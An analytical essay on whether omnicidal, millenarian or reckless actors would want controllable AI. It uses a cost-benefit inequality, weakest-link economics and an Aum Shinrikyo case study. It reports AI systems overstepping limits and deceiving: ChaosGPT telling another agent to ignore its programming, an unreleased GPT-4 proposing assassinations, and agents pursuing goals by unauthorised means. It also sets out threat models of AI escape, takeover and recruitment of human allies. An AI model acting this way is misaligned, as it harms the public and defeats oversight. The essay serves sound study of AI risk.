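# Apocalyptic, nihilist and reckless actors who may not want their AI controllable

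## Why would even a hostile developer want an AI it can control?

The self-interest argument holds that every developer has its own reasons to build an AI it can control. This applies to a dictator or a criminal gang as much as to a careful company, because an AI that has stopped obeying is no use to any of them. If the argument is right, people who work on AI safety need only find methods of control that work and cost little. The methods will then spread because everyone wants them, without anyone having to persuade developers to use them.

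The apparent exceptions include a few groups that want humanity destroyed, some people who welcome chaos, and some who would hand the world to AI on principle. Other developers want control but misjudge the risk of losing it, or know the risk and accept it. How far such people weaken the argument depends on exactly what it claims and on distinguishing a few terms that are easy to confuse.

### Control, misuse and cost

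Operators control an AI when it does what they intend and they can correct it or shut it down. They lose control when it acts against their intentions and they can no longer stop it. The field more often uses the word "alignment", which *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) defines as the extent to which AI systems act in the way their developer intended. An AI can meet this definition even if its developer intends harm.

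A misuse safeguard is a measure that stops an AI from helping with serious harm even when its operator asks for it. An AI can be under its operator's control without any such safeguard, and Guest and colleagues describe a real case. OpenAI trained GPT-4 first to be as helpful as possible, and only afterwards to be harmless. Nathan Labenz, who tested the version in between, posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI progress, and the model suggested assassinating leaders of the field, naming them and giving reasons. Nobody claims that OpenAI meant to release that version. In one sense it was better aligned than the public version, since it did more of what its user wanted.

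Making an AI controllable usually takes extra money or time, or reduces its performance. This added burden of building an AI safely rather than unsafely is called the alignment tax. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, who led the invention of a now standard way of training language models on human feedback. Christiano credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. To explain the tax, markovial and Dakara describe two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as any other, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. With the maximum tax, aligning a system destroys all of its performance, so the choice is between an unaligned AI and no AI. They expect the actual tax to fall between these extremes.

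According to the EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry, Christiano distinguishes between getting people to pay the tax, through persuasion or agreements among groups, and reducing it through technical work. The self-interest argument depends almost entirely on the technical work, since a hostile developer will not pay much for the good of others.

### The argument, premise by premise

Writers on AI rely on the argument more often than they spell it out. Spelled out, it needs four premises:

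1. The actor has aims and wants an AI in order to pursue them. A dictator wants to stay in power, a criminal wants money, a rival state wants an edge over its enemies.
2. An AI that escapes control serves none of those aims. At best the actor has wasted its investment; at worst the AI kills or subjugates the actor along with everyone else.
3. The actor understands this well enough to act on it.
4. Methods of control exist that the actor can get hold of, and they cost it less than the risk they remove.

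So the actor will use them.

The first premise comes close to describing ordinary hostility. The second is less obvious, because an escaped AI might offer a good deal to humans who helped it. The researcher Carl Shulman discussed such deals on the Dwarkesh Podcast, comparing them to the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire. Most of the forces that overthrew the Aztecs were local peoples with their own grievances, who were gradually subjugated afterwards as well. This supports the second premise but fits poorly with the third, because the allies accepted a bargain that turned out badly for them. Shulman thinks an AI could recruit human factions in the same way, by threatening individual leaders and offering very large rewards.

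In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, the interviewer asked how much to worry that Vladimir Putin or China would read a published alignment technique and use it for their own ends. Christiano called such techniques "super universally applicable". He regards getting an AI to do what you want as one of the abilities that make the technology work at all, and says that some degree of alignment makes AI systems "much more usable". A dictator would therefore want much of this alignment even if he had never thought about losing control of the AI.

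That leaves the price. Christiano's fullest treatment is an undated essay, Arbital's *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, which gives a crude model. The efficiency of a system is how cheaply it does a task compared with the best system anyone could build. Its safety is the expected fraction of its output that the user gets to keep, while the rest goes to whatever else the system is pursuing. The user's share is then efficiency multiplied by safety. A perfectly safe system at 90% efficiency yields 0.9. A fully efficient system that diverts half of its output yields 0.5, so a selfish user picks the safe one. But if safe systems are ten times less efficient than unsafe ones, the safe choice yields 0.1 and the selfish user switches. (Christiano notes that many futurists expect safety to be very close to either 0 or 1. At 0 the user gets nothing, and a selfish user who knew that would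 accept almost any loss of efficiency to avoid it.)

Christiano concludes from this that if AI can be both efficient and safe, the most serious worries go away however badly society coordinates. He thinks there is a good chance that society can cope with a 10% efficiency gap between safe and unsafe AI, partly because researchers prefer to work on projects they see as good for people, which gives safe systems a small advantage. With a tenfold gap, even a tiny amount of unsafe investment would soon have a large influence, because he estimates that in today's world a tenfold boost in productivity would multiply an investor's share of influence by somewhere between 30 and 1,000 per decade. AI Impacts' *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* similarly describes his aim as aligned AI that can compete with unaligned AI.

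Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy who now works at the AI company Anthropic, has built a strategy on the same hope. He wrote in *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* that the "big win" would be an alignment technique that is cheap and works on systems far more capable than humans, though he thought this unlikely to be imminent. By July 2025, in the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he was arguing that a company can get "very big safety benefits" for a very small safety tax, and that other companies will adopt measures that are cheap enough. He also said that too many players in AI do not believe in the risks, and that some may not even care about them. Cheapness matters so much to his plan because the plan has to work on these people too.

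The argument is simpler when applied to states. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state that loses control of its AI while rushing for superiority endangers every state, including itself. The LessWrong thread *We're all in this together* puts the point most bluntly: "China doesn't want to die any more than the US". The line comes from a discussion of banning the technology altogether, but a shared wish to survive is compatible with several policies. That wish gives each side a reason to want its own AI under control, but it does not guarantee that either will be careful enough. The loss of control described in *Superintelligence Strategy* is inadvertent, and the paper proposes that states deter reckless projects by threatening to sabotage them.

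### When does an actor adopt a safety measure?

The four premises fit into one inequality. An actor adopts a measure if

u + qL > c

Here u is how much the measure adds to the AI's usefulness for the actor's own ends, and q is how much the actor thinks it reduces the chance of losing control. L is how bad losing control would be for the actor, and c is what the actor gives up by adopting the measure, including time and performance. The units of u, L and c are arbitrary but the same, and q is a probability.

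Take an ordinary hostile developer, say a dictator who wants to rule for another thirty years. Suppose that the measure adds nothing to usefulness (u = 0), that he thinks it lowers the chance of losing control by ten percentage points (q = 0.1), that losing control would be a loss of 1,000 units to him (L = 1,000), and that the measure costs 5 (c = 5). Then u + qL is 100, which exceeds 5, so he adopts it. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how much margin the argument has when a measure costs little. He would still adopt it if he thought it lowered the risk by just over half a percentage point, or if it cost nearly twenty times as much. Assuming u = 0 is also unfavourable to the argument, since Guest and colleagues, like Christiano, hold that alignment makes a system straightforwardly more useful to its developer.

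With u at zero, the condition can fail in three places.

For some actors, L may be zero or negative. An omnicidal actor, meaning a person or group that wants all or nearly all humans dead, may not mind an escaped AI that kills everyone. A millenarian group, which expects the present world to end soon and a better one to replace it, might see loss of control as the end it expects. Nihilistic violent extremism is violence driven by hatred of society and a wish for its collapse rather than by a political programme, and people drawn to it may see little to lose. Someone who believes in AI succession, the view that AI should, or may rightly, replace humans as the dominant beings, might want an AI that nobody can stop. Christiano's essay already allowed for some of this. Arbital's list of reasons for choosing an unsafe system includes that users may share its values or may value the growth of intelligence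 for its own sake. If L is −1,000 and the other numbers stay the same, qL is −100, and the measure takes away something the actor wants. If L is 0, the choice depends on whether u alone exceeds c.

q may be too low. What counts is the actor's own estimate, so a developer who believes that a measure lowers the risk by a tenth of a percentage point will value it at 1 unit and decline to pay 5, even if the true reduction is a hundred times larger. A developer that wants control but underestimates the risk of losing it, or that knowingly accepts the risk, is a reckless developer. Dictators may be especially prone to the mistake. As tetraspace, in *Alignment to Evil*, points out, a ruler who fires subordinates for bringing gloomy news about alignment does not solve alignment.

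c may be too high. Above 100 units our dictator stops paying, though he is well informed and would very much like to live. Krueger (2023), in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, gives the example of keeping a human in the loop, which he expects to become really hard and really expensive. Competition pushes c up as well, because a month's delay costs more when a rival is a month behind.

Krueger also objects that, even where the condition holds, private incentives to invest in safety are too weak, because safety in the sense of human survival is a common good. In the inequality, L is the loss to one actor. The dictator counts his own death and the end of his regime, but he ignores eight billion other deaths or gives them less weight. He will therefore reject expensive safety measures that would be worthwhile for the world as a whole.

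Guest and colleagues describe a harmful consequence of this, which they call the dangerous valley. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer stands to gain 200 units from deploying an AI, with L still at 1,000, and puts the chance of losing control at 30%. The expected loss is 300, so it does not deploy. Someone then publishes a free technique that cuts the chance to 10%. The expected loss falls to 100, and the developer deploys. The safety technique worked as intended, but everyone else's risk from that system has risen from zero to 10%. The self-interest argument predicts that developers will adopt cheap safety measures, but whether the result is safe enough for anyone else depends on how much risk those measures leave.

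### Control by a hostile operator

If a dictator gets a powerful AI that does exactly what he says, the result may be a disaster for everyone he wants to oppress or conquer. In the discussion paper *Aligned with Whom*, Korinek and Balwit separate direct alignment, which concerns the goals of whoever operates the system, from social alignment, which concerns the effects on society at large. Guest and colleagues call the case of a hostile operator the bad principal problem. If the party an AI obeys wants to misuse it, better alignment helps that party do so. Hendrycks and colleagues see the same danger between states, since a country that builds and controls a highly capable AI directly threatens the survival of its peers.

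Christiano argues that even a very authoritarian ruler today depends on many people to carry out orders, which leaves those people some power. With capable and obedient AI, one person could give the orders and machines could carry them out. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, he grants that neglecting alignment would leave a bigger buffer between society and malicious uses of AI. But he thinks this would sacrifice more than almost any other way of maintaining the buffer, and that it would be much better not to have the computing power or the powerful AI in the first place. He is also concerned enough about AI itself taking over to consider the trade a bad one.

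The adoption condition also shows why misuse safeguards will not spread as control methods do. For someone who wants to build a bioweapon, a measure that stops the AI from helping has a negative u, and it does not raise q if the AI was already obedient. That actor would reject the measure even if it were free. A hostile actor can also remove safeguards from a system that someone else built, most easily from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. For these reasons, Guest and colleagues recommend measures that work without the hostile actor's consent, namely limits on the open release of the most powerful models and on malicious actors' access to large computing clusters.

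### The lowest sea wall

The exceptions could be very rare and still matter, because AI safety may be a weakest-link problem, in which everyone's safety depends on the least careful participant. The idea comes from economics. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island called Anarchia, whose inhabitants each build a sea wall on their own stretch of coast. Once the sea tops the lowest wall, it floods the whole island. In *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, the economist Michael Brooks writes this as G = min{gᵢ}, where gᵢ is the height of each islander's wall and G is the protection they all get. With an ordinary public good, G would be the sum of the contributions.

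Hirshleifer's result was fairly cheerful. When contributions add up, each person is tempted to enjoy what the others provide and save the expense. On Anarchia that temptation disappears, because an islander who skimps on the wall gets flooded too. Brooks reproduces a two-player version from a later textbook. Building costs each player 1, and each receives a benefit of 2 only if both build:

| | Other player builds | Other player does not build |
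|---|---|---|
| You build | 1 for you, 1 for the other | −1 for you, 0 for the other |
| You do not build | 0 for you, −1 for the other | 0 for each |

Each player should build if they think the other is more than 50% likely to build, and save their money if they think it is less than 50% likely. According to the textbook, it is sensible to expect both to build, since both do better that way. This is a simple version of the self-interest argument, because both players stay dry without either needing to care about the other.

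It works because both players want to stay dry. If one of them gains nothing from the wall, that player will not build whatever the other does, and the other then has no reason to build either. Brooks also shows a milder version, in which an islander who would like a tall wall builds only as high as a less nervous neighbour, because the extra height would be wasted. Similarly, one reckless AI developer could lower the standards of careful ones. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Christiano describes how a company that would ideally keep the risk very low might accept much more, reasoning that if it does not kill everyone, somebody else will.

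However, Brooks's main purpose is to attack the example. A nervous islander can build a wall around all of her own land, including the inland side. On Brooks's square island, which two people share, that means walling three sides instead of two. This costs more, but whether she drowns no longer depends on her neighbour's choice.

It is disputed whether AI developers could defend themselves against another developer's rogue AI. Karnofsky thinks they might. He suggests in the 80,000 Hours interview that if most of the world's AI resources were in responsible hands, those companies could use their own AIs to detect and counter rogue ones, and he observes that the side with 90% of the resources has usually won. This defence would have to work against an AI capable of hiding, copying itself and recruiting allies. If it does work, others can contain the danger from a single careless or malicious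 developer, and the weakest-link formula overstates the harm that developer can do to everyone else.

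## Would a group that wants humanity dead want a controllable AI?

An actor that wants humanity dead may not mind dying too, so L, its loss if its AI escapes, can be zero. Whether it would still want a controllable AI depends on how it plans to use it. A planner, which uses AI for a chosen act of destruction such as spreading an engineered disease, needs the AI to obey. A releaser doesn't, because it sets an AI loose and accepts whatever follows.

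*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015), comes close to distinguishing planners from releasers. It describes people who deliberately make an AI dangerous. Some act as planners by giving a finished system harmful orders, or by reversing its objective so that an AI built to cure cancer tries to cause as many cases as possible. Others act as releasers by helping an unsafe AI escape from the laboratory that is testing it, perhaps because they believe that all intelligent beings should be free. *Unethical Research* (Pistono and Yampolskiy, 2016) lists who might want a malevolent AI, including doomsday cults, depressed people seeking "suicide by AI" and psychopaths who want a place in the history books. Any of them could act as a planner or a releaser.

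Under the adoption condition from the previous section, u + qL > c, the planner and the releaser can make different choices about the same measure. Suppose L is 0 for both, and a measure that makes the AI more obedient costs 5. The planner finds obedience useful, say u = 20, and adopts the measure because 20 exceeds 5. The releaser gets nothing from obedience (u = 0) and declines. Because L is 0, neither cares how much the measure lowers the risk of losing control.

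A group that plans to use an AI as a weapon and a group that wants to set one loose would both reject a safeguard against misuse, even if it were free. The first group would have a worse weapon if its AI refused to help with killing, and the second would be releasing a less dangerous AI.

So the planner is an exception to the premise that everyone fears an escaped AI, but still adopts cheap methods of control, as the self-interest argument predicts. Better methods may then help someone carry out a massacre. However, the planner may not want every part of operator control. It wants an AI that does what the planner intends, and has less use for the ability to correct the AI or shut it down, which the police could also use if they seized the computers.

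### The trade-off between misalignment and misuse

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) examines this problem for misuse in general. It describes two ways that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI superior to humans in virtually all cognitive capacities, could lead to catastrophe. If an AGI's goals differ from those its designers intended, it may seek power, because power helps with almost any goal, and it may be capable enough to take power from humanity altogether. If its goals match those of the people in charge, those people can use it to dominate everyone else.

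Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that catastrophic misuse would be extremely hard without any alignment, and perhaps often impossible in practice, because alignment techniques make an AI predictable and useful. Most of the misuse they discuss is subjugation, but the reasoning also applies to a planner who wants everyone dead, since a plan with many steps fails if the AI is unreliable. Well-aligned AGI would therefore suit the planner. A releaser has no plan for a disobedient AI to spoil, so misaligned AGI would suit them.

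They think the dilemma may be avoidable. An AI aligned with the interests of every being that matters morally would take everyone's interests into account. Alignment also comes in degrees, so an AI might be aligned well enough not to take over but not well enough for anyone to use it in a catastrophe. Alignment could also be too weak to prevent a takeover but strong enough for someone to use the AI in a single catastrophic act. They distinguish static alignment, in which the AI shares its operators' present goals, from dynamic alignment, in which it keeps up as those goals change. Static alignment leaves less room for misuse, since the AI and the misuser may come to want different things before a long plan is complete. That is weak protection against someone who wants to kill everyone, because their goal is unlikely to change and they need the AI to adopt it only once.

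Techniques for controlling AI work for almost any goal. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and someone with different preferences can use it to train different behaviour. Representation engineering alters a model's internal activations, and can make the model less honest as easily as more honest. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", which introduced a method in which a model supplies the feedback in place of humans, acknowledges that the method makes it easier to train "pernicious systems".

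How much this helps a planner depends on their access to the model. Anyone who can type to a model can try to talk it out of its safeguards. Retraining it requires at least a service that lets customers adjust it. Altering its activations requires a copy of the model, which outsiders can get if a company publishes it or they steal it. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out, a small amount of further training can cheaply overwrite the behaviour a company has instilled.

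They suggest methods that reduce the risk of a takeover without giving anyone fine-grained command of an AI's behaviour, a programme they call worst-case AI safety. Candidates include robustness research, which aims to keep a model's behaviour stable even when it is given hostile inputs, and AI control, which tries to limit the damage an AI can do even if it is working against its operators. They put more weight on social measures, such as slowing down races between developers, requiring outside risk assessments before release and checking who buys computing power, because these rarely reduce one of the two risks while increasing the other.

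Robustness hinders a user who wants to turn somebody else's benign AI to murder, but a planner who trains their own AI to kill would also want it to be robust, so that nobody could talk it out of killing. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that a perfectly robust system might resist redirection even if its designers had chosen its goals badly, and an omnicidal designer would choose bad goals on purpose.

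They conclude that some influential techniques probably do make catastrophic misuse more likely, but they call this speculative and do not think it is enough on its own to justify giving up on alignment. *Position* (2026), a paper warning that alignment researchers are unintentionally building a toolkit for censors, also rejects halting the research, arguing that badly aligned systems already harm people and that the stakes rise as AI becomes more autonomous. The case for continuing seems stronger still when the feared misuse is omnicide, because any developer of powerful AI could lose control of it by accident, whereas people who plan omnicide are rare. But if everybody had access to the most powerful models, the potential planners would come from billions of people instead of a few companies' staff, which could weaken that case.

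### How writers imagine a deliberate catastrophe

Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, argued in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023) that one such person might be enough to cause a catastrophe. He starts from two hypotheses. The first is that machines can have human-level intelligence, because human brains are biological machines. The second is that a computer that learned as well as a human would generally surpass humans, because it could copy itself, pool what the copies learned and read far faster than any person. He concludes that once researchers understood the principles of superintelligence, somebody could build a superintelligent AI that pursues goals on its own, including one whose goals do not guarantee human well-being. He calls such an AI "potentially rogue", meaning that it could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity.

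In a section headed "Genocidal Humans", Bengio explained who might build a rogue AI. Anger, hatred, sociopathy and psychosis already drive some people to violence, but the damage is limited because such people are fairly rare and individuals lack the means to harm humanity as a whole. A public recipe for a rogue AI would give them the means, especially if the code and hardware were easy to get. One person could then ask the AI for ways to destroy humanity. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, need huge capital and expertise, and each bomb destroys only a city or region. Bengio did not expect safeguards to hold, since users had found ways around ChatGPT's within months and any hacker could write new instructions for an open-source model. He added that AI was not yet powerful enough for genocidal instructions to work.

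The word "rogue" is a little misleading here, because Bengio's AI is a danger to humanity but obeys the person who gives it the order. That person is therefore a planner. Bengio is right that it offers little protection that such people are rare, if one of them is enough. The more doubtful assumptions are that ordinary people could get the recipe and the hardware, and that nobody else would have a better AI to stop the attack.

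*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, sorts possible omnicides by who intends the killing: nobody, a state, an institution, individuals or an AI. In its story about individuals, companies develop detailed simulations of the world for planning and sell cheap access to the public. Some customers simulate murder and terrorism and compete on leaderboards for the most shocking act. Talk of destroying humanity becomes common, at first partly as a joke, and some people come to mean it. They want to punish humanity for past genocides or harm to the environment, give AI a fresh start without human flaws, end human suffering, or feel the power of killing everyone.

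Several groups then use the simulations to train themselves and their AI systems for an attack. A plan to kill everyone could normally fail at many points, but these groups find the problems in advance by rehearsing. When they launch the real attack, most or all humans die.

The AI's obedience matters at every step of this plan, because a rehearsal is useless if the AI behaves differently in the real attack. Critch and Tsimerman present the story as a possibility to avoid and do not estimate how likely it is. The story's weakest point is the simulator, which would have to predict how governments and billions of people would respond. If it could do that, governments could also use it to rehearse their defence.

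Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) claim in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that simply releasing rogue AIs could cause mass destruction, even if nobody told the AIs to harm people. They suggest that those who might do this include people who see AI as humanity's rightful successor, workers who want revenge after automation has ruined them, and people so attached to a chatbot companion that they demand autonomy for it. Many of these people would not want anyone dead, so if the claim is true, someone could cause a massacre without intending one. Hendrycks et al. also point out that sociopaths and psychopaths make up around 3% of the population. That figure is weak evidence of the danger, since hardly any of them try to kill strangers, let alone everyone.

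The claim about release depends on what an AI would do without human control. An AI that didn't seek power, drift from its original goals or deceive people could be left to itself and harm nobody. A separate chapter of the *Overview* discusses how AIs might come to do these things.

### ChaosGPT

Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate the danger of release with ChaosGPT, a program that was briefly famous in April 2023. ChaosGPT is an imperfect example of their claim because its user told it to destroy humanity.

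ChaosGPT was a modified version of Auto-GPT, an open-source program released a few days earlier that used OpenAI's language models to pursue goals with little supervision. Auto-GPT split each goal into smaller tasks and worked through them. It could search the web, save files and consult other AI agents. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, this version ran on GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's paid service. The user assigned it the character of a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI". The Quint, an Indian news site, listed its five goals: to wipe out humanity, dominate the world, spread chaos, control people through manipulation, and live forever. The user also switched on "continuous mode", which let the program run without asking permission for each step. The program displayed a warning that it might run forever or do things the user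 would not normally authorise.

ChaosGPT began by searching Google for the most destructive weapons. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) reports that the program found an article about the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear bomb tested in 1961, and planned to tweet about it to attract followers interested in such weapons. It then set up a second AI agent to research deadly weapons, but that agent replied that it was focused on peace. ChaosGPT tried to deceive the agent and told it to ignore its programming. When this failed, ChaosGPT went back to searching Google by itself. The Decoder adds that it planned to gain power by manipulating people through Twitter while staying within the law. By the time of Vice's report, the experiment's only effect on the world had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

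ChaosGPT failed because it was not capable of much. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that it could not make successful long-term plans, break into computers, or survive and spread. Auto-GPT in general often got stuck repeating tasks because it had lost track of having done them. ChaosGPT also depended on OpenAI's servers for every step of its reasoning, so the company could have cut it off at any time.

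The user combined the two strategies by giving a destructive order, as a planner would, and then giving up the right to approve each step, as a releaser might. An omnicidal actor with a much better agent could do the same. The actor would need the AI to adopt the goal but would not need to supervise it afterwards.

There appears to be no later documented case with a public record of someone giving an agent the goal of destroying humanity. The closest is a self-described "evil" bot on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *“Evil” AI bots plot “total human extinction” and the end of humanity* (Gwilliam, 2026) reported that the bot had posted a manifesto calling for the eradication of humanity. We can't tell from the manifesto whether the bot's owner ordered it, and writing a manifesto is very different from acting on it.

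The same uncertainty affects less extreme cases. In February 2026, *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026) relayed a programmer's account of an AI agent of unknown ownership that had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. One reader objected that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing its instructions. If its owner had asked for the attack, the agent was following instructions.

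Agents have become far more capable since ChaosGPT, and some have caused serious trouble without being told to do anything destructive. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) traces a series of such incidents to agents that pursued their assigned goals by means nobody had authorised. The incidents support the idea that an AI can do harm without hostile instructions, but they give much less support to the idea that releasing one would kill everyone, because an agent that oversteps the limits of a task is still working to complete it.

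### Would a serious omnicidal actor rely on release?

Such a group might want a controllable AI, because it couldn't count on an uncontrolled one to kill everyone. To get that result, it would give the order and make sure the AI followed it.

Even people who worry about misaligned AI concede much of this. Bengio grants that such an AI may cause harm but is not certain to. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung take seriously the objections that extreme power might be little more useful to an AI than moderate power, and that an AI might act on a jumble of learned habits and never pursue any one goal to the end. They reply that an AI with an open-ended goal would benefit from almost unlimited resources, and that any system worth calling AGI could plan and would therefore notice the advantages of power. But they also accept that some misaligned systems may pose a comparatively low risk. A takeover also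 doesn't have to end in extinction, and the catastrophes they consider include one in which humans survive but lose control of their future.

Misaligned AGI has been compared to superintelligent aliens who are about to arrive on Earth with unknown intentions. The visit would be much too dangerous even if the aliens might come in peace, so people who want to live have good reason to be cautious. If the chance that everyone dies were 20%, nearly everyone would find it intolerable, but an omnicidal actor would see an 80% chance of failure.

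An omnicidal actor can have reason to try to control an AI even if the attempt will probably fail. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI has a 60% chance of killing everyone if it tries to carry out an order to do so, and a 20% chance if someone releases it without orders. The actor has only a 30% chance of making it obey, and if this fails, the AI escapes and is as dangerous as if it had been released. The chance of omnicide is then 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 20%, or 32%, compared with 20% if the actor releases the AI without trying to control it.

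Trying to control the AI takes time, however. If it delays the attack by a year, and the police have a 40% chance of stopping the group during that year, the chance of omnicide falls to about 19%, and releasing the AI without control serves the group's aim slightly better. But if the group could download a control method that needed no extra time and worked 80% of the time, the chance would rise to 52%, and the group would do better to control the AI. In this example, a safety technique would make the group considerably more dangerous.

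The comparison favors release because it assumes that the actor already has an AI that could kill everyone on its own. A planner could use a weaker AI. One that solved a single hard problem in designing a pathogen might be enough for a group that could manage the rest, whereas releasing the same AI would probably achieve nothing. Planners could therefore become dangerous sooner than releasers.

So the objection is largely right about people who want everyone dead and plan carefully. They would usually want an AI that obeys them, at least until it has adopted their goal. Releasing an uncontrolled AI would still appeal to an omnicidal actor who lacked the skill to control one, feared arrest, or wrongly believed that any uncontrolled AI was certain to kill everyone. It would appeal more to people who would be satisfied with chaos or with AI running free, since they might count the release as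 a success even if most of humanity survived.

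## What did Aum Shinrikyo want, and what could it do?

The Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in and around Tokyo in the early 1990s, and killed people with the nerve agent sarin in 1994 and 1995. It is the best-documented group to have tried to bring about the end of the world, so its history is a rare chance to test the guesses about planners and releasers.

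Much of the evidence comes from a team led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, which interviewed former members for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Several of those members were on death row. *オウム真理教* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), the Japanese second edition of the team's report, warns that some informants misremembered things and that the head of the biological programme never agreed to talk. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* draws somewhat more reassuring conclusions from the same interviews. Bleek worked on the early stages of the project, so his brief is a second opinion on its evidence, not an independent check.

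### From preventing the end to starting it

Chizuo Matsumoto, who later took the name Shoko Asahara, was a partially blind acupuncturist who had once paid a fine over the medicines he sold. In 1984 he opened a yoga school in a small Tokyo studio. A year later a magazine printed a photograph that seemed to show him levitating cross-legged. Recruits came looking for similar experiences, and in his early sermons he forbade killing.

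In 1985 Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, began to claim that he had a mission to save the world from a coming catastrophe. He taught that people could still prevent it if Aum trained at least 30,000 monks and nuns, who would have to cut ties with their families and hand over everything they owned. According to *The Anti-Semitism of Japan's Aum Shinrikyo*, from the Israeli counter-terrorism institute ICT, he also claimed to be Jesus, which let him add Armageddon and the Last Judgment to a Buddhist doctrine.

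Aum never came near 30,000 monks and nuns. Danzig and colleagues count 30 at the end of 1987, 117 a year later and 390 at the end of 1989. In August 1988 the group opened a commune near Mount Fuji, and at about that time Asahara stopped promising to save everyone and began to speak of saving Aum's own people. Bleek, relying on the religion scholar Ian Reader, describes the change in three steps: at first Asahara and his followers would avert the apocalypse, later they alone would survive it, and finally they should hasten it by launching attacks.

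Aum's first killings had more ordinary motives. In September 1988 a follower accidentally drowned during religious training. Aum was applying for legal status as a religion, so its leaders burned the body and told nobody. The dead man's friend had seen what happened, and when he tried to leave the group in early 1989 they strangled him. In April Asahara preached on *poa*, the idea that an enlightened person may kill someone who is accumulating bad karma, to spare them a worse rebirth. That November his followers murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer acting for members' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son. Asahara told the killers they had done the family good. The doctrine he had produced after the fact to excuse one murder set no limit on how many people a believer could kill.

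According to Danzig and colleagues, Asahara had decided by 1989 to hasten Armageddon instead of waiting for it. He then postponed the plan because he saw a chance to gain control of Japan without violence in an upcoming parliamentary election. He would take a loss as a sign from heaven to go ahead with the destruction. Aum ran 25 candidates in February 1990 and spent about $7 million. Asahara won 1,783 of roughly 500,000 votes, and no Aum candidate won a seat.

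Bleek treats this election defeat as the apparent trigger for the turn to mass violence. Danzig dates the start of that turn to before the election, which only interrupted it. In both accounts, Asahara tried to win power by ordinary means before he attacked the public, which would be odd if he mainly wanted everyone to die.

### Did Aum want everyone dead?

Some writers think Aum wanted to kill everyone, or nearly everyone. According to a passage reproduced by Apologetics Index, Aum's most central belief was that the world could be saved only if almost everyone in it died. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton called his book on the group *Destroying the World to Save It*. If these writers are right, Aum was omnicidal, though it may have meant to spare its own members. But the Apologetics Index passage also says that disciples always assumed someone else would start the violence, which suggests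 that few of them joined in order to kill.

There is good evidence that the leaders expected to survive. In 1990, while they were preparing to spread what they believed was botulinum toxin, Asahara told his followers to attend a three-day seminar on Ishigaki, an island far south-west of Tokyo, where they would be safe from the coming disaster. About 1,000 people went. In June 1994, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, Aum announced its own government with Asahara as "sacred ruler". The Los Angeles Times (1995) said this shadow government was meant to run the world after the apocalypse. The US State Department, in a text reproduced in the Naval Postgraduate School's *Aum Supreme Truth (Aum)*, said the group aimed to take over Japan and then the world.

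Asahara may never have decided how many people would survive for Aum to rule. EBSCO's *Aum Shinrikyo (religious movement)* reports that he expected Aum to govern Japan, but also that he believed a new cosmic cycle would begin once humanity had ceased to exist. His plans for bringing this about are also unclear. In the Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Cult a Threat to U.S., Panel Told*, a US Senate investigator cites Japanese sources who thought that Aum might have tried to start a war between Japan and the United States in November 1995. This claim is second-hand and speculative, but it fits Asahara's prophecy that the two countries would fight the final war.

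Aum is therefore better described as a millenarian group willing to kill on an enormous scale than as one that wanted humanity extinct. Asahara would have had a great deal to lose from an escaped AI (a large L in the adoption condition), because an AI that killed everyone would have killed him too and left him no kingdom. He resembles the dictator in the self-interest argument more than someone who does not mind dying.

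### Members, money and software

Aum had about 4,000 members in 1989 and, by Bleek's account, about 10,000 in Japan by 1995. It had many more in Russia. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a staff statement from a few months after the Tokyo attack, records a claimed membership of up to 65,000, including 30,000 to 50,000 Russians. Most of the officials and experts the staff consulted estimated 40,000 to 60,000 members worldwide. The Russian members may have mattered less than their number suggests, since Japanese citizens held all the highest posts and Aum tried and failed to recruit a Russian engineer to fix its sarin plant.

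The Japanese government estimated Aum's assets at more than 100 billion yen, or about $1 billion. Some of this came from members' homes and savings. Aum also rented out headgear that supposedly matched the wearer's brain waves to Asahara's, for $10,000 a month, and sold his bath water. It ran noodle restaurants, a dating service, a babysitting firm and a computer retailer called Maha Posya. One town reportedly paid it $9.2 million to leave. The Japanese press reported that an Aum computer company paid a Taiwanese supplier about $300 million over three years, which indicates the size of the business but not its profit.

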